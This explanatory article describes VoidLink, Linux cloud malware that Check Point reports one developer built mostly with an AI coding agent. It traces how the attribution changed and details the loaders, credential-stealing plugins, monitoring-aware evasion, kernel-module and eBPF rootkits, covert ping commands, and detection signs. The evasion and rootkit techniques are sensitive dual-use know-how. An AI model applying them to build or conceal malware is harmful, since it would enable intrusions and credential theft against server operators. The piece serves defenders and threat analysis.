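# VoidLink: the Linux malware that Check Point says one developer built with an AI agent

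## What kind of malware is VoidLink, and what is an AI coding agent?

VoidLink is a set of malicious tools for gaining hidden, lasting access to Linux servers in the cloud. Check Point Research's *Unveiling VoidLink* (2026) first described it publicly on 13 January. A week later, Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reported that an AI model had written almost all of it, probably under the direction of one person, who had a first working version in under a week. The claim drew attention because VoidLink had at first looked to Check Point like a large effort by an advanced group, while the AI-written malware documented before it came mostly from inexperienced attackers or largely copied what open-source tools already did.

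Check Point Research is the research arm of Check Point, an Israeli company that sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the story. Its first report ends by naming two Check Point products that protect against VoidLink. A post on Check Point's company blog calls the case a turning point and recommends "security tools that can adapt at machine speed". Some of the press repeated the company's framing. CTech's headline, *The long-awaited era of sophisticated AI-generated malware has likely begun*, was taken word for word from the second report's conclusion. The larger claims are therefore worth checking against the work of other security firms, several of which have since examined the malware themselves.

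### How an intrusion with a malware framework unfolds

A malware framework is a set of tools that work together to carry out intrusions. Unlike a simple password stealer, which does one job, a framework lets an operator run a whole intrusion, over months if necessary, and choose different tools for each victim.

VoidLink is a post-compromise tool, which an attacker installs after breaking into a server by some other route. For example, an attacker might scan the internet for servers running old software with a known flaw, use that flaw to get into an online shop's rented Linux server, and then install VoidLink. Talos, the threat research group at the network-equipment maker Cisco, tracks one group that uses VoidLink. Talos is highly confident that this group gets into servers with login details it already holds or through flaws in Java server software.

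The attacker may soon lose access to the shop if the company patches the flaw, so the attacker installs an implant, a program that runs on the compromised machine and carries out the operator's orders. The implant contacts the command-and-control (C2) server, which the operator uses to send orders to implants and receive stolen data. The implant usually has to open the connection, because firewalls tend to block connections from outside and allow those that a company's own servers start. It checks in at intervals, and the makers of frameworks put effort into making this traffic look like ordinary web use. The operator works from a control panel, often a web page with a list of compromised machines and a menu of commands.

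An implant usually has only basic functions built in, which keeps it small. For anything more, the operator sends it a plugin, a small module that the implant loads into memory to add one function. One plugin might list the machine's users, and another might search it for passwords. Because the plugin runs from memory, it doesn't have to leave a file on the disk for a virus scanner to find.

On the shop's server, a plugin finds both the password the website uses to read the customer database and a key to the company's cloud account that an administrator left behind. The implant sends them to the C2 server. The key is far more useful to the operator than the shop's server, because it lets them log in to other machines as if they were an employee, install implants there too, and keep access after the company fixes the original flaw.

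The operator also installs a rootkit, software that hides files, processes or network connections from the machine's administrators. An administrator who lists the programs running on the server will see all of them except the implant.

Real cases follow much the same course. *LinkPro*, from the French security firm Synacktiv, describes an intrusion into servers hosted by Amazon. Synacktiv traced it to a vulnerable server running Jenkins, a program that companies use to build and test software. The intruder then installed a backdoor that hid itself and waited for a special network packet to activate it.

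Employees who find a strange file often upload it to VirusTotal, a public service where anyone can have a file scanned and researchers look for new malware. Malware developers sometimes upload their own work too, to see whether scanners recognise it. Check Point's research on VoidLink began with a copy somebody had submitted there.

Such frameworks are common, and some have lawful users. Talos groups VoidLink with Manjusaka, Alchimist, SuperShell and Cobalt Strike. Cobalt Strike, the best known of them, is a commercial product that security teams buy to test their employers' defences and that criminals use in pirated copies. It is therefore hard to infer a framework's purpose from its design. In its first report, Check Point Research could not tell whether VoidLink's makers meant to sell it as a testing tool, offer it to criminals or deliver it to a single customer.

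### Why attackers want Linux servers in the cloud

Most malware targets Windows, and attackers and defenders have given Linux less attention. Yet much of the cloud runs on Linux. Even in Microsoft's Azure cloud, 66% of the processor cores that customers use run Linux. Microsoft also says that Linux-based infrastructure supports ChatGPT, GitHub and Microsoft 365, according to Cloud Native Now's *Azure Linux 4.0 Signals Microsoft’s Commitment to Open Source AI Infrastructure*.

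Much of the software on these servers runs in containers, which are isolated packages with their own files and their own view of the system. Docker is a widely used tool for creating containers, and Kubernetes manages large numbers of them, for example by starting new ones when old ones fail. In a survey by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, CNCF (2026), 82% of organisations that use containers ran Kubernetes in live service, up from 66% in 2023. The foundation hosts the Kubernetes project, so its respondents may favour the system more than companies at large do, but the increase is still fairly clear.

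Docker's *What is a container?* contrasts containers with virtual machines, each of which imitates a whole computer and starts its own operating system. Containers on one machine share that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so the separation between them is weaker than between virtual machines. An intruder who breaks out of one container and gains control of the machine can reach every other container on it.

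Credentials are the larger prize for an attacker. A program in the cloud has to prove its identity to databases, storage and other programs many times an hour, with nobody there to type a password, so its passwords and keys must be stored where it can read them. An implant with sufficient rights on the same machine can read them too. Kubernetes' *Overview* lists storing passwords, access tokens and SSH keys among the system's functions. SSH keys are the usual way to log in to a Linux server remotely. Sysdig sells cloud security software, and its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) advises anyone who finds traces of VoidLink to replace the SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials and Kubernetes tokens on the affected systems.

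VoidLink also collects credentials for Git, the standard system for storing source code and tracking changes to it, so Check Point inferred that software engineers might be among its targets. An attacker with an engineer's Git credentials can read a company's unpublished code. If the account can also change that code, the attacker may be able to add malicious code to a product the company delivers to its customers, which is known as a supply-chain attack.

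Spies have the same reasons as thieves to target these machines. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, October 2026) describes a campaign against government Linux servers that combined custom malware with advanced credential theft.

### Why it is hard to hide inside the kernel

A rootkit is most effective in the kernel. The kernel is the only part of a Linux system with unlimited access to the hardware, as CNCF's *eBPF* explains, and other programs have to send it requests. For example, an administrator's tool for listing processes gets its list from the kernel. A rootkit in the kernel can remove the implant from that list before the tool receives it.

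The traditional way in is a kernel module, which is code loaded into the core of the operating system, where it can change what every other program sees. Hardware makers regularly write kernel modules to make their devices work with Linux, but even they find it difficult, partly because the inside of the kernel keeps changing. Kroah-Hartman explains in *The Linux Kernel Driver Interface* that the interface ordinary programs use is so stable that very old programs still run, but the interfaces within the kernel are not guaranteed to stay the same. Kernel developers rename functions and rearrange data structures whenever they see a better way. Even the same source code can produce incompatible modules if the compiler or build settings differ, because pieces of data then end up at different places in memory, and a module that uses the wrong location will read or overwrite something else.

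A developer must therefore build a module for the exact kernel on which it will run. Every Linux distribution, such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, has several supported releases, and each release comes with several kernels. Kroah-Hartman warns that anyone who tries to keep up with them all "will go insane over time". He advises developers to submit their modules to the official kernel, where whoever changes an interface also fixes the code that depends on it, but a rootkit developer can hardly do that.

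Earlier rootkits only partly solved the problem. Sysdig gives the example of Krasue, which carries seven prebuilt versions and doesn't work on a kernel that none of them fits. Diamorphine has to be compiled on the victim's machine, and many servers lack the tools for that. VoidLink's C2 server can build a module for each victim's kernel, a method Sysdig had not seen in malware before.

A faulty kernel module can also bring down the whole machine, whereas an ordinary program normally fails alone. For an intruder, a crash draws administrators' attention to the server that the rootkit was supposed to keep them from examining. Some of VoidLink's development files show how much trial and error it takes to build a working rootkit. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* found ten successive versions of a program whose only purpose was to hide network connections from one administrative tool.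 The developers had abandoned an earlier method that made the kernel unstable.

That program used eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checked programs inside the kernel. Engineers made it for monitoring and networking, and it avoids some of the risk of kernel modules. Before an eBPF program runs, a component called the verifier confirms that it will finish and will not access memory outside its bounds. eBPF programs also depend less on a particular kernel version, because they reach the rest of the kernel through helper functions whose interface stays stable even as developers add new ones. These advantages help rootkit authors too. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, the verifier is a safety tool and does not inspect what a program is doing, so a program that hides a connection can pass the check if it doesn't endanger the system. The backdoor that Synacktiv found used eBPF both to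 conceal itself and to wait for its activating packet. However, loading an eBPF program normally requires high privileges, which an intruder must first obtain, and unlike a module, the program cannot call arbitrary kernel functions.

### From chatbot to coding agent

A programmer who uses an AI chatbot describes a function and gets back a snippet of code. The programmer pastes it into the project, runs it and, if it fails, copies the error message back into the chat. The model has only what the programmer pastes in, and the programmer must fit the pieces together. That is little work for a short script but a large part of the job in a project with tens of thousands of lines and several programming languages.

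An AI coding agent is a language model that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human typing. It may be the same model that powers a chatbot, but the software around it gives it access to the project's files and lets it run programs and read the results. Suppose the online shop's programmer asks an agent to add discount codes. The agent reads the relevant files, lists the changes needed, edits the database code and the checkout page, then writes and runs tests. If a test fails, the agent traces the fault, edits the code again and reruns the tests. The programmer reviews the finished change.

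By late 2025 this was an established way to do ordinary software work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) dates the start of the shift to that year and names Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and TRAE among the tools behind it. Developers described what they wanted in structured text files, and agents implemented, tested and revised it. The digest gives no figures for how many programmers had switched. Check Point found that most people on criminal forums in early 2026 still asked AI models for malware the way they would type a query into a search engine.

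TRAE is a programming environment, an application for writing, running and correcting code, made by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its paid agent mode, TRAE SOLO, is meant for ordinary programmers, and Check Point says VoidLink's developer used it.

Agents also use some practices of human teams, such as the sprint, a short, fixed block of planned work that ends in software that runs and can be tested. Human teams often allow two weeks for a sprint. An agent may need far less time, but the sprint is still useful because it leaves the programmer with a working version to go back to if the agent breaks something later.

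Uplift is the extra capability an attacker gains from AI compared with what the same person could do without it. Finished malware, however good, does not show how much uplift its developer got, because that depends on what the developer could already do. A novice with an agent might produce something they could not have written alone, while an expert might produce what they could have written anyway, only much sooner. Check Point describes VoidLink's developer as closer to the expert, with deep knowledge of security. It says the developer handed nearly all the coding to the agent but directed and reviewed the work.

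## How did Check Point find VoidLink, and how did its account change?

Sven Rath, a security researcher in Vienna, came across VoidLink in December 2025, a few months after joining Check Point. In his earlier job, he had attacked clients' systems with their permission to test their defences, and had written malware as part of that work. After Check Point's second report, Rath and Pedro Drimel, who leads the company's cybercrime research team, described the investigation on the podcast Cybersecurity Today. Much of what follows about the discovery comes from their recollection.

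### A file in an unusual language

Rath was looking for interesting Linux malware on VirusTotal, using a rule that flagged newly submitted files containing rootkit components. A few arrived each day, and most were compiled copies of open-source malware. VoidLink stood out because it was written in Zig, a fairly new language for low-level programs. Sysdig later described it as the first known Chinese-language malware written in Zig.

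The file also had far more features than Rath was used to seeing. It had a plugin system, a programming interface for writing more plugins, and several rootkits. It could identify several cloud providers and move between containers. It also tried to detect and avoid security monitoring products, which is common in Windows malware but rarer on Linux, where fewer machines run such products. Rath told Cybersecurity Today that none of the techniques was new, but that VoidLink stood out for the quality of its engineering and the number of its features.

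A line of text inside the file gave the version of the implant's core as 3.0. Rath concluded that a large framework had reached its third generation without researchers noticing it. That inference was natural but weak, since a developer can put any version number on a first attempt. Sysdig later noticed the label "v3" on many components and listed it as one sign that an AI model had helped.

### What an upload to VirusTotal shows

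A file on VirusTotal shows that somebody had a copy on the day of the upload, but not who they were or how they got it. The file may have come from a victim, from somebody who found it on the internet, or from the developer as a test. Rath gave the example of a developer who finds that five of 40 scanning engines flag a new program, then revises it until none do, or until it gets past the one product that matters. When the podcast's host suggested that this had happened with VoidLink, Rath replied that Check Point didn't know.

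Some of the evidence does favour the developer. Many of the files that Check Point Research collected contained debug symbols, which preserve the programmer's function names. Malware authors usually remove them because they make the program much easier to analyse. The plugins looked unfinished too. One was a test that did nothing. Another was meant to gain higher privileges, but the developer had compiled it for a Mac, so it wouldn't have worked on a Linux server.

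The dates also fit. The earliest planning document is dated 27 November, and Check Point Research says a compiled version was on VirusTotal by 4 December. A week is very little time for a developer to build an implant and install it on a victim's server, and for the victim to notice and upload it. But this argument assumes that the project began in late November. Even if a developer uploaded the file, there could still be victims, because an attacker can test an unfinished program on a real target.

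### Daily builds and an open server

An implant has to contain the address of its C2 server, and Rath found that VoidLink's server provided the latest version of the malware. Rath downloaded a new build and found more features than the day before. The next day's build had still more, and Rath could barely keep up while writing the technical analysis. These downloads gave Check Point a record of how quickly the malware was growing, which later proved more useful than the team had expected.

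Rath then asked Check Point's threat intelligence team to monitor the server and went on holiday for two weeks over Christmas, hoping that nobody else would publish first. By the time Rath returned, the team had got into the control panel and had copies of the source code, 37 plugins and the framework's documentation.

The developer had made two mistakes. For a short time, anyone could open the control panel without a login. The server also had an open directory, a configuration error that lets any visitor list and download the server's files, and this exposed much of the project.

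Besides the source code and plugins, the directory held many planning documents in Chinese, written in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists). Check Point Research listed folders for development plans, designs, coding standards, technical research, progress reports, bug analyses, test results and deployment guides. The directory also contained helper files that TRAE, the AI programming environment, creates automatically. These files preserved parts of the developer's early instructions to the AI agent, but not the full conversation. Check Point thinks the developer copied them to the server along with the source code.

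### The first report and the "developers"

Check Point Research published its first article on VoidLink on 13 January 2026. It attributed the malware to "Chinese-affiliated developers" but said their exact affiliation was unclear. The control panel was in Chinese, and the files appeared to come from a Chinese-affiliated development environment. Check Point said the developers had strong skills in several programming languages, including Go, Zig and C, and deep knowledge of how operating systems work. It inferred from the design and thorough documentation that VoidLink's purpose was probably commercial. It had seen no infections. Check Point Research added on the company's blog that the planning and investment behind VoidLink were typical of professional threat actors.

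The 13 January article didn't say how many developers there were or how long they had worked. Check Point's later descriptions of its first impression are more specific. In a statement quoted by CTech, the company said it had believed "a well-resourced organization" was behind VoidLink, possibly for espionage. In March, Check Point Research wrote that it had initially assessed that a coordinated group had worked intensively for months. Drimel recalled that the team had considered whether VoidLink was a commercial rival to existing frameworks or a project linked to a state. The researchers may well have believed all this at the time, but Check Point's published account changed less than these recollections suggest.

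Check Point already had at least some of the leaked material when it wrote about "developers" in its first article. That article showed the control panel, counted 37 plugins and cited the documentation as evidence of a commercial purpose, which matches Rath's account of what was waiting after the Christmas holiday. The documents therefore seem to have misled Check Point at first and helped it only later. Part of the leak may have reached the researchers after the article, because Drimel said that AI had fooled them before they had access to the rest of the source code and other material. Neither Rath nor Drimel gave exact dates.

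### Outside researchers

Sysdig followed up on Check Point's first article by examining VoidLink's binaries, the compiled files that run on a victim's machine, and published its analysis on 16 January. It estimated a 70–80% probability that the developer had used AI. Sysdig thought a skilled Chinese-speaking developer had most likely supplied the security expertise and the architecture, and used AI to write the more routine code faster. The Hacker News (2026) credited Sysdig as the first to point to AI help and described Check Point's second report as support for Sysdig's hypothesis.

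The day before the second report, Check Point Research's weekly news summary still described VoidLink as an apparently China-affiliated toolkit that was evolving rapidly and had no confirmed infections. It didn't mention AI. Such summaries mostly repeat earlier news, so this one is weak evidence of what the researchers believed by then.

The second report doesn't mention Sysdig. Check Point Research thanked an outside researcher, known as @huairenWRLD, who investigated VoidLink in response to the first article and then collaborated with the company. Check Point didn't specify what this person contributed, so it is hard to tell whether outsiders prompted it to reconsider or whether it was already doing so.

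Sysdig suspected from the malware itself that AI had helped build VoidLink, and said so four days before Check Point did. It had much less evidence than Check Point, and it attributed less of the work to AI than Check Point eventually did. In March, Check Point Research wrote that AI's role had been invisible until the developer's security failure exposed it, which may describe Check Point's own experience but not Sysdig's.

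### From a team to one person

The leaked plans divided the work among three teams and scheduled it over more than 30 weeks. Rath and Drimel believed this at first. "We fell into the trap," Rath told Cybersecurity Today. But the builds Rath had downloaded were gaining features much faster than the schedule allowed. The researchers looked at the documents again and concluded that they were instructions for an AI agent, which had worked through the tasks of all three teams.

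The mismatch in pace shows that nobody followed the schedule as written. It doesn't prove by itself that one person and an agent did the work, because a team could have started earlier than the documents suggest or worked faster than planned. Check Point also relied on the TRAE helper files and the close match between the coding standards and the source code.

Check Point Research published its new account on 20 January. The table compares it with the first.

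| Question | 13 January | 20 January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made VoidLink? | "Developers", number not given | Probably one person directing an AI agent | Revised |
| What was the documentation for? | A sign of a commercial product | Largely a plan for the agent to carry out | Revised |
| How skilled were the makers? | Highly skilled, with command of several languages | A capable developer, but the agent wrote nearly all the code | Partly revised |
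| How good is the malware? | Far more advanced than typical Linux malware | Advanced and well engineered | Kept |
| Is there a link to China? | Yes, but the exact affiliation is unclear | Documents in Chinese; Check Point still thought a link likely | Kept |
| What was VoidLink for? | Unclear, probably commercial | No new answer | Left open |
| Were there known victims? | None | None | Kept |

Check Point still regarded the developer as an expert, but it needed different reasons. Its first article treated code in several languages as evidence that the malware's authors had mastered them. That evidence is much weaker if an agent wrote the code. Rath argued on Cybersecurity Today that the developer still had to understand Linux, malware and system design to specify what the agent should build, but he acknowledged that the developer had used a language model to write the specifications too.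 The case for the developer's expertise therefore depends on how much of the design came from the developer, which is harder to see in the finished malware.

Check Point still linked VoidLink to China, because the leaked documents were also in Chinese. Eli Smadja, a group manager at Check Point Research, told CTech that the developer probably had ties to China. Neither report named a person or an organisation.

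Check Point became more certain that only one person was involved. On 20 January it said this was "likely", and in a statement to The Hacker News that day Smadja referred to "what appears to be a single actor". Rath was "pretty much sure". By March, Check Point Research stated without qualification that a single developer had built VoidLink, although it presented no new evidence for this.

VoidLink had no known victims in January, but Cisco Talos later reported that a group that deploys it had victims in the technology and financial sectors.

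## How does VoidLink work, and how can it be detected?

An operator who has broken into a server starts VoidLink by running the first of two loaders, programs of about nine kilobytes each that only fetch and start other software. The first loader contacts the C2 server and downloads the second, which downloads the implant. Sysdig found that both loaders run what they download straight from memory, so the implant is never saved to the infected server's disk. A virus scanner that checks files can find at most the first loader, which contains very little code to recognise.

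The loaders also use false names. The first gives itself a name in square brackets, which is how a process list shows kernel threads, the kernel's own background tasks. Every Linux system runs many of these, so an administrator scrolling through the list will probably overlook the loader. It can still be distinguished because it has a program file behind it, which a genuine kernel thread normally doesn't.

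The version of the implant that Sysdig measured was 1.2 megabytes, more than a hundred times the size of a loader. The second loader can resume an interrupted download, so a poor connection delays the infection but doesn't prevent it.

### What the implant does first

The implant's core keeps track of its state, communicates with the C2 server and carries out tasks. Rhys Downing of the security company Ontinue identified four modules that the core loads at startup (*VoidLink: Dissecting an AI-Generated C2 Implant*, 2026). One passes each command to the part of the program that can carry it out. Another manages how the implant hides, and a third inserts code into other running programs. The last looks for debuggers, which analysts use to run a program step by step.

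The implant then checks which cloud provider hosts the machine by querying the provider's metadata service, an internal address at which a rented machine can look up facts about itself, such as its region and type. It can recognise Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, and Check Point Research found plans to add Huawei, DigitalOcean and Vultr.

Amazon's metadata service can also issue temporary credentials, but Downing noticed that the implant doesn't request them. It looks for Amazon keys in environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. This version can therefore steal less from a company that relies on temporary credentials and leaves no permanent keys on its servers, although an operator could add a plugin that requests the temporary ones.

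The implant also checks whether it is inside a container, which the operator may want to break out of before doing anything else.

### Plugins

The implant provides basic operations that all its plugins can use, such as reading a file, opening a network connection or sending a message to the operator, so each plugin doesn't need its own code for them. Cobalt Strike works in a similar way, and Check Point thinks VoidLink's developers took the idea from it.

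These shared operations send requests directly to the kernel, whereas most Linux programs go through a standard library. Some security tools monitor programs by watching that library, so they would miss what a VoidLink plugin does. A tool that watches requests as they reach the kernel could still record it.

The control panel offered 37 plugins when Check Point examined it, and the appendix to its report describes 35. The table groups those 35 by purpose.

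| Purpose | Plugins | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 12 | List users, processes, disks and network settings; map nearby machines and the services they offer |
| Credentials | 7 | Collect SSH keys, password hashes, browser logins, and keys held in environment variables or the system's password store |
| Containers | 3 | Explore a Kubernetes cluster; look for ways out of a container or to gain higher privileges |
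| Movement between machines | 3 | Spread over SSH; route the operator's traffic through the infected server |
| Remote control | 2 | Give the operator a command line and a file manager |
| Persistence | 3 | Start the implant again after a reboot, on a schedule or alongside another program |
| Erasing traces | 3 | Remove entries from logs and command histories; falsify the dates on files |
| Other | 2 | A test plugin that does nothing and a privilege exploit that doesn't work |

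VoidLink has somewhat fewer distinct functions than plugins. Three plugins come in ordinary and "stealth" versions, and two of the reconnaissance plugins report much the same basic facts about the process they run in.

An operator can combine the plugins to carry out a whole intrusion. On the online shop's server, a credentials plugin might find an SSH key. The plugin that spreads over SSH then tries to log in to each machine the server has connected to before, slowly enough to attract little attention. Where it succeeds, the operator can install another implant and use a persistence plugin so that the implant survives a reboot. The plugin for cleaning logs removes only the lines that contain chosen keywords, which is less conspicuous than emptying the log.

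The container plugins depend largely on weak settings, and they check for problems such as a container that runs with far more privileges than it needs or a Kubernetes account that can read other programs' secrets. Sysdig inferred some of these checks from the plugins' purpose, so its list may not be exact. Correcting such settings leaves the plugins fewer ways to break out of a container.

A few plugins make little sense on a server. One steals passwords and cookies from Chrome and Firefox, but servers rarely have a web browser. Cisco Talos noted that malware rarely targets Linux desktops, which relatively few people use. Those users include software engineers and administrators, whose computers often store credentials for their company's cloud systems. Talos also found signs that a Windows version of the implant exists, but could not obtain a copy.

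### The operator's panel and the disguised traffic

The operator controls VoidLink from a Chinese-language web page whose menu has three parts. The dashboard lists the infected machines, provides a command line on each and includes a builder for new implants. The "Attack" part has functions such as stealing credentials, moving to other machines and wiping evidence. The "Infrastructure" part covers files, plugins, tasks and network tunnels.

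In the builder, the operator chooses an implant's functions, how cautiously it behaves and how often it checks in. An implant that checks in every few seconds carries out orders almost at once, but defenders might notice the steady traffic. Checking in every few hours makes it harder to spot but delays its response to orders. The operator can change these settings while the implant is running and can upload their own plugins.

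The panel also has three kinds of account, which Talos lists as "SuperAdmin", "Operator" and "Viewer". Talos says VoidLink records every action. Few comparable frameworks have such controls, which are useful when managers or lawyers have to oversee an operation. They would suit a company that tests its clients' defences, but also a criminal group or a state agency with several staff.

The implant and the C2 server can communicate through what looks like ordinary web traffic, through DNS requests, which computers use to look up the network addresses of websites, or through ICMP, the protocol behind the "ping" that administrators use to check that a machine is responding. A layer that the developers named VoidStream encrypts the messages and handles them the same way on every route. If a company blocks one route, another may still work.

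Encryption hides a message's contents, but an unusual connection can still attract attention, so VoidLink disguises its web traffic. It can make stolen data look like an image, part of a web page or an exchange between two ordinary programs. It also measures how busy the server is and adjusts its contact times to match, with settings for working hours and quiet periods. Regular connections at three in the morning would look odd on a server that normally sends little data at night.

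VoidLink has a mesh mode for servers without internet access, in which implants pass messages to one another until they reach one with internet access. Check Point found this function unfinished in the files it analysed in January. Talos described it in February as a way to get around network restrictions, but did not say whether it had seen the mode in use.

### How VoidLink adapts to security software

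Before it does anything conspicuous, the implant checks for security and monitoring products and for protective settings in the kernel. Sysdig found that it looks for 11 such products, including CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Falco, by process name or installation folder. It uses the results to calculate a risk score and select an evasion strategy, which other parts of the framework then follow.

Suppose the operator has implants on two of the online shop's servers. One is an old test machine with no security software. The other handles payments and runs CrowdStrike's product, which records what programs do and raises an alarm when they behave suspiciously.

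On the test machine, the implant finds no security product, gives the server a low risk score and selects a mode called "aggressive". The operator orders a port scan, which finds the services other machines offer by trying to connect to them. The scan runs at normal speed, and the operator soon has a list of further targets.

On the payment server, the implant finds CrowdStrike's process, gives the server a high score and selects a mode called "paranoid". The same order now produces a slower scan. Many connection attempts within a few seconds are a common reason for an alarm, but the same number spread over a longer time may not trigger one. The operator gets the same list, but later, so the security software slows the intruder down even if it never raises an alarm.

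Check Point gives the slower port scan as its example of this behaviour. It is less clear whether the implant also checks in less often on monitored servers. Sysdig reports a basic delay between check-ins of about four seconds on an unmonitored server and only about one second on a monitored one, the reverse of what one would expect. The maximum delay rises from one second on an unmonitored server to five on a monitored one, but this means the unmonitored server's maximum is shorter than its basic delay. Either the code contains a mistake or the values don't mean what their labels suggest. The random variation in timing also rises under monitoring, from 20% to 30%, which makes the check-ins harder to recognise as a regular pattern.

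The method is also limited because the implant can adapt only to security products it recognises. Sysdig says its commercial product, Sysdig Secure, doesn't use the process name that VoidLink looks for. VoidLink would probably treat a server with only that product installed as unmonitored, and so act less carefully even though its actions were being recorded.

VoidLink also defends itself against analysts. It keeps parts of its code encrypted in memory except while they are running, so memory scanners have less to find. It checks whether anyone has modified it or attached a debugger, and deletes itself if it detects tampering. It overwrites files with random data before deleting them, to prevent recovery.

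### Three kinds of rootkit

VoidLink has three kinds of rootkit, which work at different depths in the system.

The simplest hiding method is a preloaded library. Most Linux programs use shared libraries for routine jobs such as listing files, and Linux lets a user name a library for programs to load before the others. An attacker can supply one that leaves chosen files out of the list. Elastic's *Hooked on Linux* traces this method to the early 2000s. The library is easy to install and cannot crash the kernel, but it deceives only programs that load it. A tool with its own built-in copy of the standard functions will still show the hidden files.

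The other two kinds are kernel modules and eBPF programs, which work inside the kernel. Attackers benefit from eBPF's lower risk of a crash. Elastic points out that they also benefit because many companies configure their servers to refuse kernel modules without a trusted signature, and this rule does not stop eBPF programs.

VoidLink selects among these based on the victim's kernel version, but the analysts disagree on the rule. The table shows the result of each published rule for five kernel versions.

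| Victim's kernel | Check Point's and Ontinue's rule | Sysdig's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | Preloaded library | Kernel module |
| 4.18 | Kernel module | Kernel module |
| 5.4 | Kernel module | Kernel module and eBPF together |
| 5.15 | eBPF | Kernel module and eBPF together |
| 6.1 | eBPF | eBPF |

According to Check Point, VoidLink also uses the preloaded library on any kernel if the operator has switched off the kernel rootkits, and it uses eBPF only where the kernel supports it.

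The analysts most likely disagree because they took their rules from different builds. Check Point saw the samples change quickly, and Sysdig examined five of them. However, Ontinue's file was one of those five, so either Ontinue or Sysdig may also have misread the code. Files that Elastic Security Labs analysed in March support Sysdig on the oldest kernels. They include a kernel module written for version 3.10, where Check Point's rule would allow only the preloaded library. But those files record how the rootkits developed, and the finished implant may not use every module the developer wrote. Defenders should therefore look for all three kinds of rootkit, whatever kernel a server runs.

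### Building a kernel module for each victim

A kernel module has to match the victim's kernel exactly, so VoidLink's C2 server builds modules for specific kernels. The implant first reports the exact kernel version, which network ports to hide, and whether the machine has the tools for building a module. The C2 server then prepares a suitable module or eBPF program and sends it back, and the implant loads it. The server can keep a copy for later victims with the same kernel. Such matches will be common because many companies use the same few Linux distributions.

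This arrangement lets the implant stay small and still work on kernels its developer has never seen. The developer can also fix the rootkit on the C2 server without replacing installed implants. Defenders can't rely on finding the same module file on every infected machine, because different kernels receive different modules. Talos reports that VoidLink can also build plugins on demand for different Linux distributions.

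This method has drawbacks for the attacker. An implant that cannot reach the C2 server cannot obtain a new module, and each request is another connection that somebody might notice. Sysdig also found a larger, 1.9-megabyte version of the implant that doesn't need the server for this. It carries the rootkit's source code and some ready-made modules. It tries to build a module on the victim's machine and, if that fails, uses a ready-made one. It then has the same weakness as older rootkits, because a ready-made module may not fit the machine.

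A server that requires kernel modules to have a trusted signature will reject even a module that matches its kernel, unless the attacker can get around the signature check.

### Why two network tools need two hiding methods

Administrators commonly list a Linux machine's network connections with netstat or the newer ss. The two tools show much the same information but get it from the kernel in different ways, so a rootkit that hides a connection from one may leave it visible in the other.

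Netstat reads a list of connections that the kernel writes as text, one per line. VoidLink's kernel module hides a connection by removing its line while the kernel is writing the list. Netstat then reads the shortened list and cannot detect that a line is missing.

The newer tool, ss, doesn't read this text. It requests the list of connections from the kernel, which returns one record for each. VoidLink's developers first tried to remove records inside the kernel, but this made the kernel unstable. They then switched to an eBPF program that lets the kernel return the full list and alters it in ss's memory, so that ss treats the hidden record as padding at the end of the previous one and skips it.

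VoidLink's rootkit is a hybrid of a kernel module and an eBPF program. The module hides processes, files and itself, and also hides network connections from netstat. The eBPF program only hides connections from ss. Elastic had rarely seen this combination in real attacks. The developers also tried hiding processes with eBPF, but later versions use the module for that, probably because it was more reliable.

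Elastic traced the rootkit through at least four generations, each adapted to newer kernels or better at avoiding detection. In the latest, the module does almost nothing for the first three seconds after it loads, so a security product that inspects new modules as they load will find nothing suspicious. The module then begins to interfere with the kernel. It is disguised as a driver from the chipmaker AMD. It can also protect chosen processes by discarding an administrator's command to stop them and reporting that the command succeeded.

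The operator can also send commands directly to the kernel module, which checks incoming pings for a hidden marker and carries out the commands in those that have it. These commands can, for example, hide another process, give a program full administrator rights or destroy the evidence. This works even after a company has blocked the implant's connection to the C2 server, as long as pings still reach the machine.

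### Signs that defenders can look for

Searching for known malicious files, the most familiar way to find malware, works poorly against rootkits. Elastic tested this on VirusTotal with ten other Linux rootkits. On average, about 30 of some 66 scanning engines recognised the original files. When Elastic added a single empty byte to each file, which doesn't change how the rootkit works, the average fell to about 18. VoidLink produces different modules for different kernels, so defenders can expect similar trouble with it and have a better chance of finding it by its behaviour.

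Running a program from memory is one such sign. To start the implant, the loaders must ask the kernel to create a file that exists only in memory and then to run it. Falco, a free tool that monitors programs' requests to the kernel, includes a rule for this by default. Some legitimate software does this too, so an administrator has to list the known exceptions. The sign is much stronger when the process also has the name of a kernel thread. Sysdig recommends watching for both, though it has a commercial interest because it sells detection rules for Falco.

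The implant's later actions also leave traces. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a set of ready-made searches for server logs, covers many of them, including unexpected queries to the cloud's metadata service, attempts to escape a container, new scheduled jobs and changes to the list of SSH keys a server accepts. Most of these searches would also detect many other intruders, so a match does little to identify which malware is responsible.

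A newly loaded kernel module deserves attention because most servers load few of them in normal use. Linux can record every module load, whichever program requests it. The kernel also logs one warning when a module comes from outside the official kernel and another when it lacks a valid signature. Sysdig found that VoidLink's module is labeled as part of the official kernel to avoid the first warning, but a server that checks signatures may still log the second. If the log names a module that no longer appears in the list of loaded modules, the module may be hidden. A driver labeled as AMD's is also suspicious on a machine without an AMD processor.

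An administrator can list the loaded eBPF programs and look for one attached to the function through which other software receives network data, which Elastic considers unusual on a working server. VoidLink also deceives ss by altering its memory. This requires an eBPF function intended for debugging, and Linux commonly logs its use. Security and monitoring products use eBPF too, so defenders first need to know which programs belong on their machines. Elastic also suggests a setting that stops ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, but it would do little against VoidLink because the operator needs administrator rights to install the rootkit.

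Unanswered pings can reveal the operator's hidden channel for sending commands. A machine normally replies to each ping, but VoidLink's module discards those that contain commands so that no reply draws attention to them. A server that answers most pings but ignores a few is therefore suspicious. A server that answers none is not, because many companies block pings altogether. If the operator changes the marker that identifies a command, a search for the original marker will fail, but the pings that contain commands will still go unanswered.

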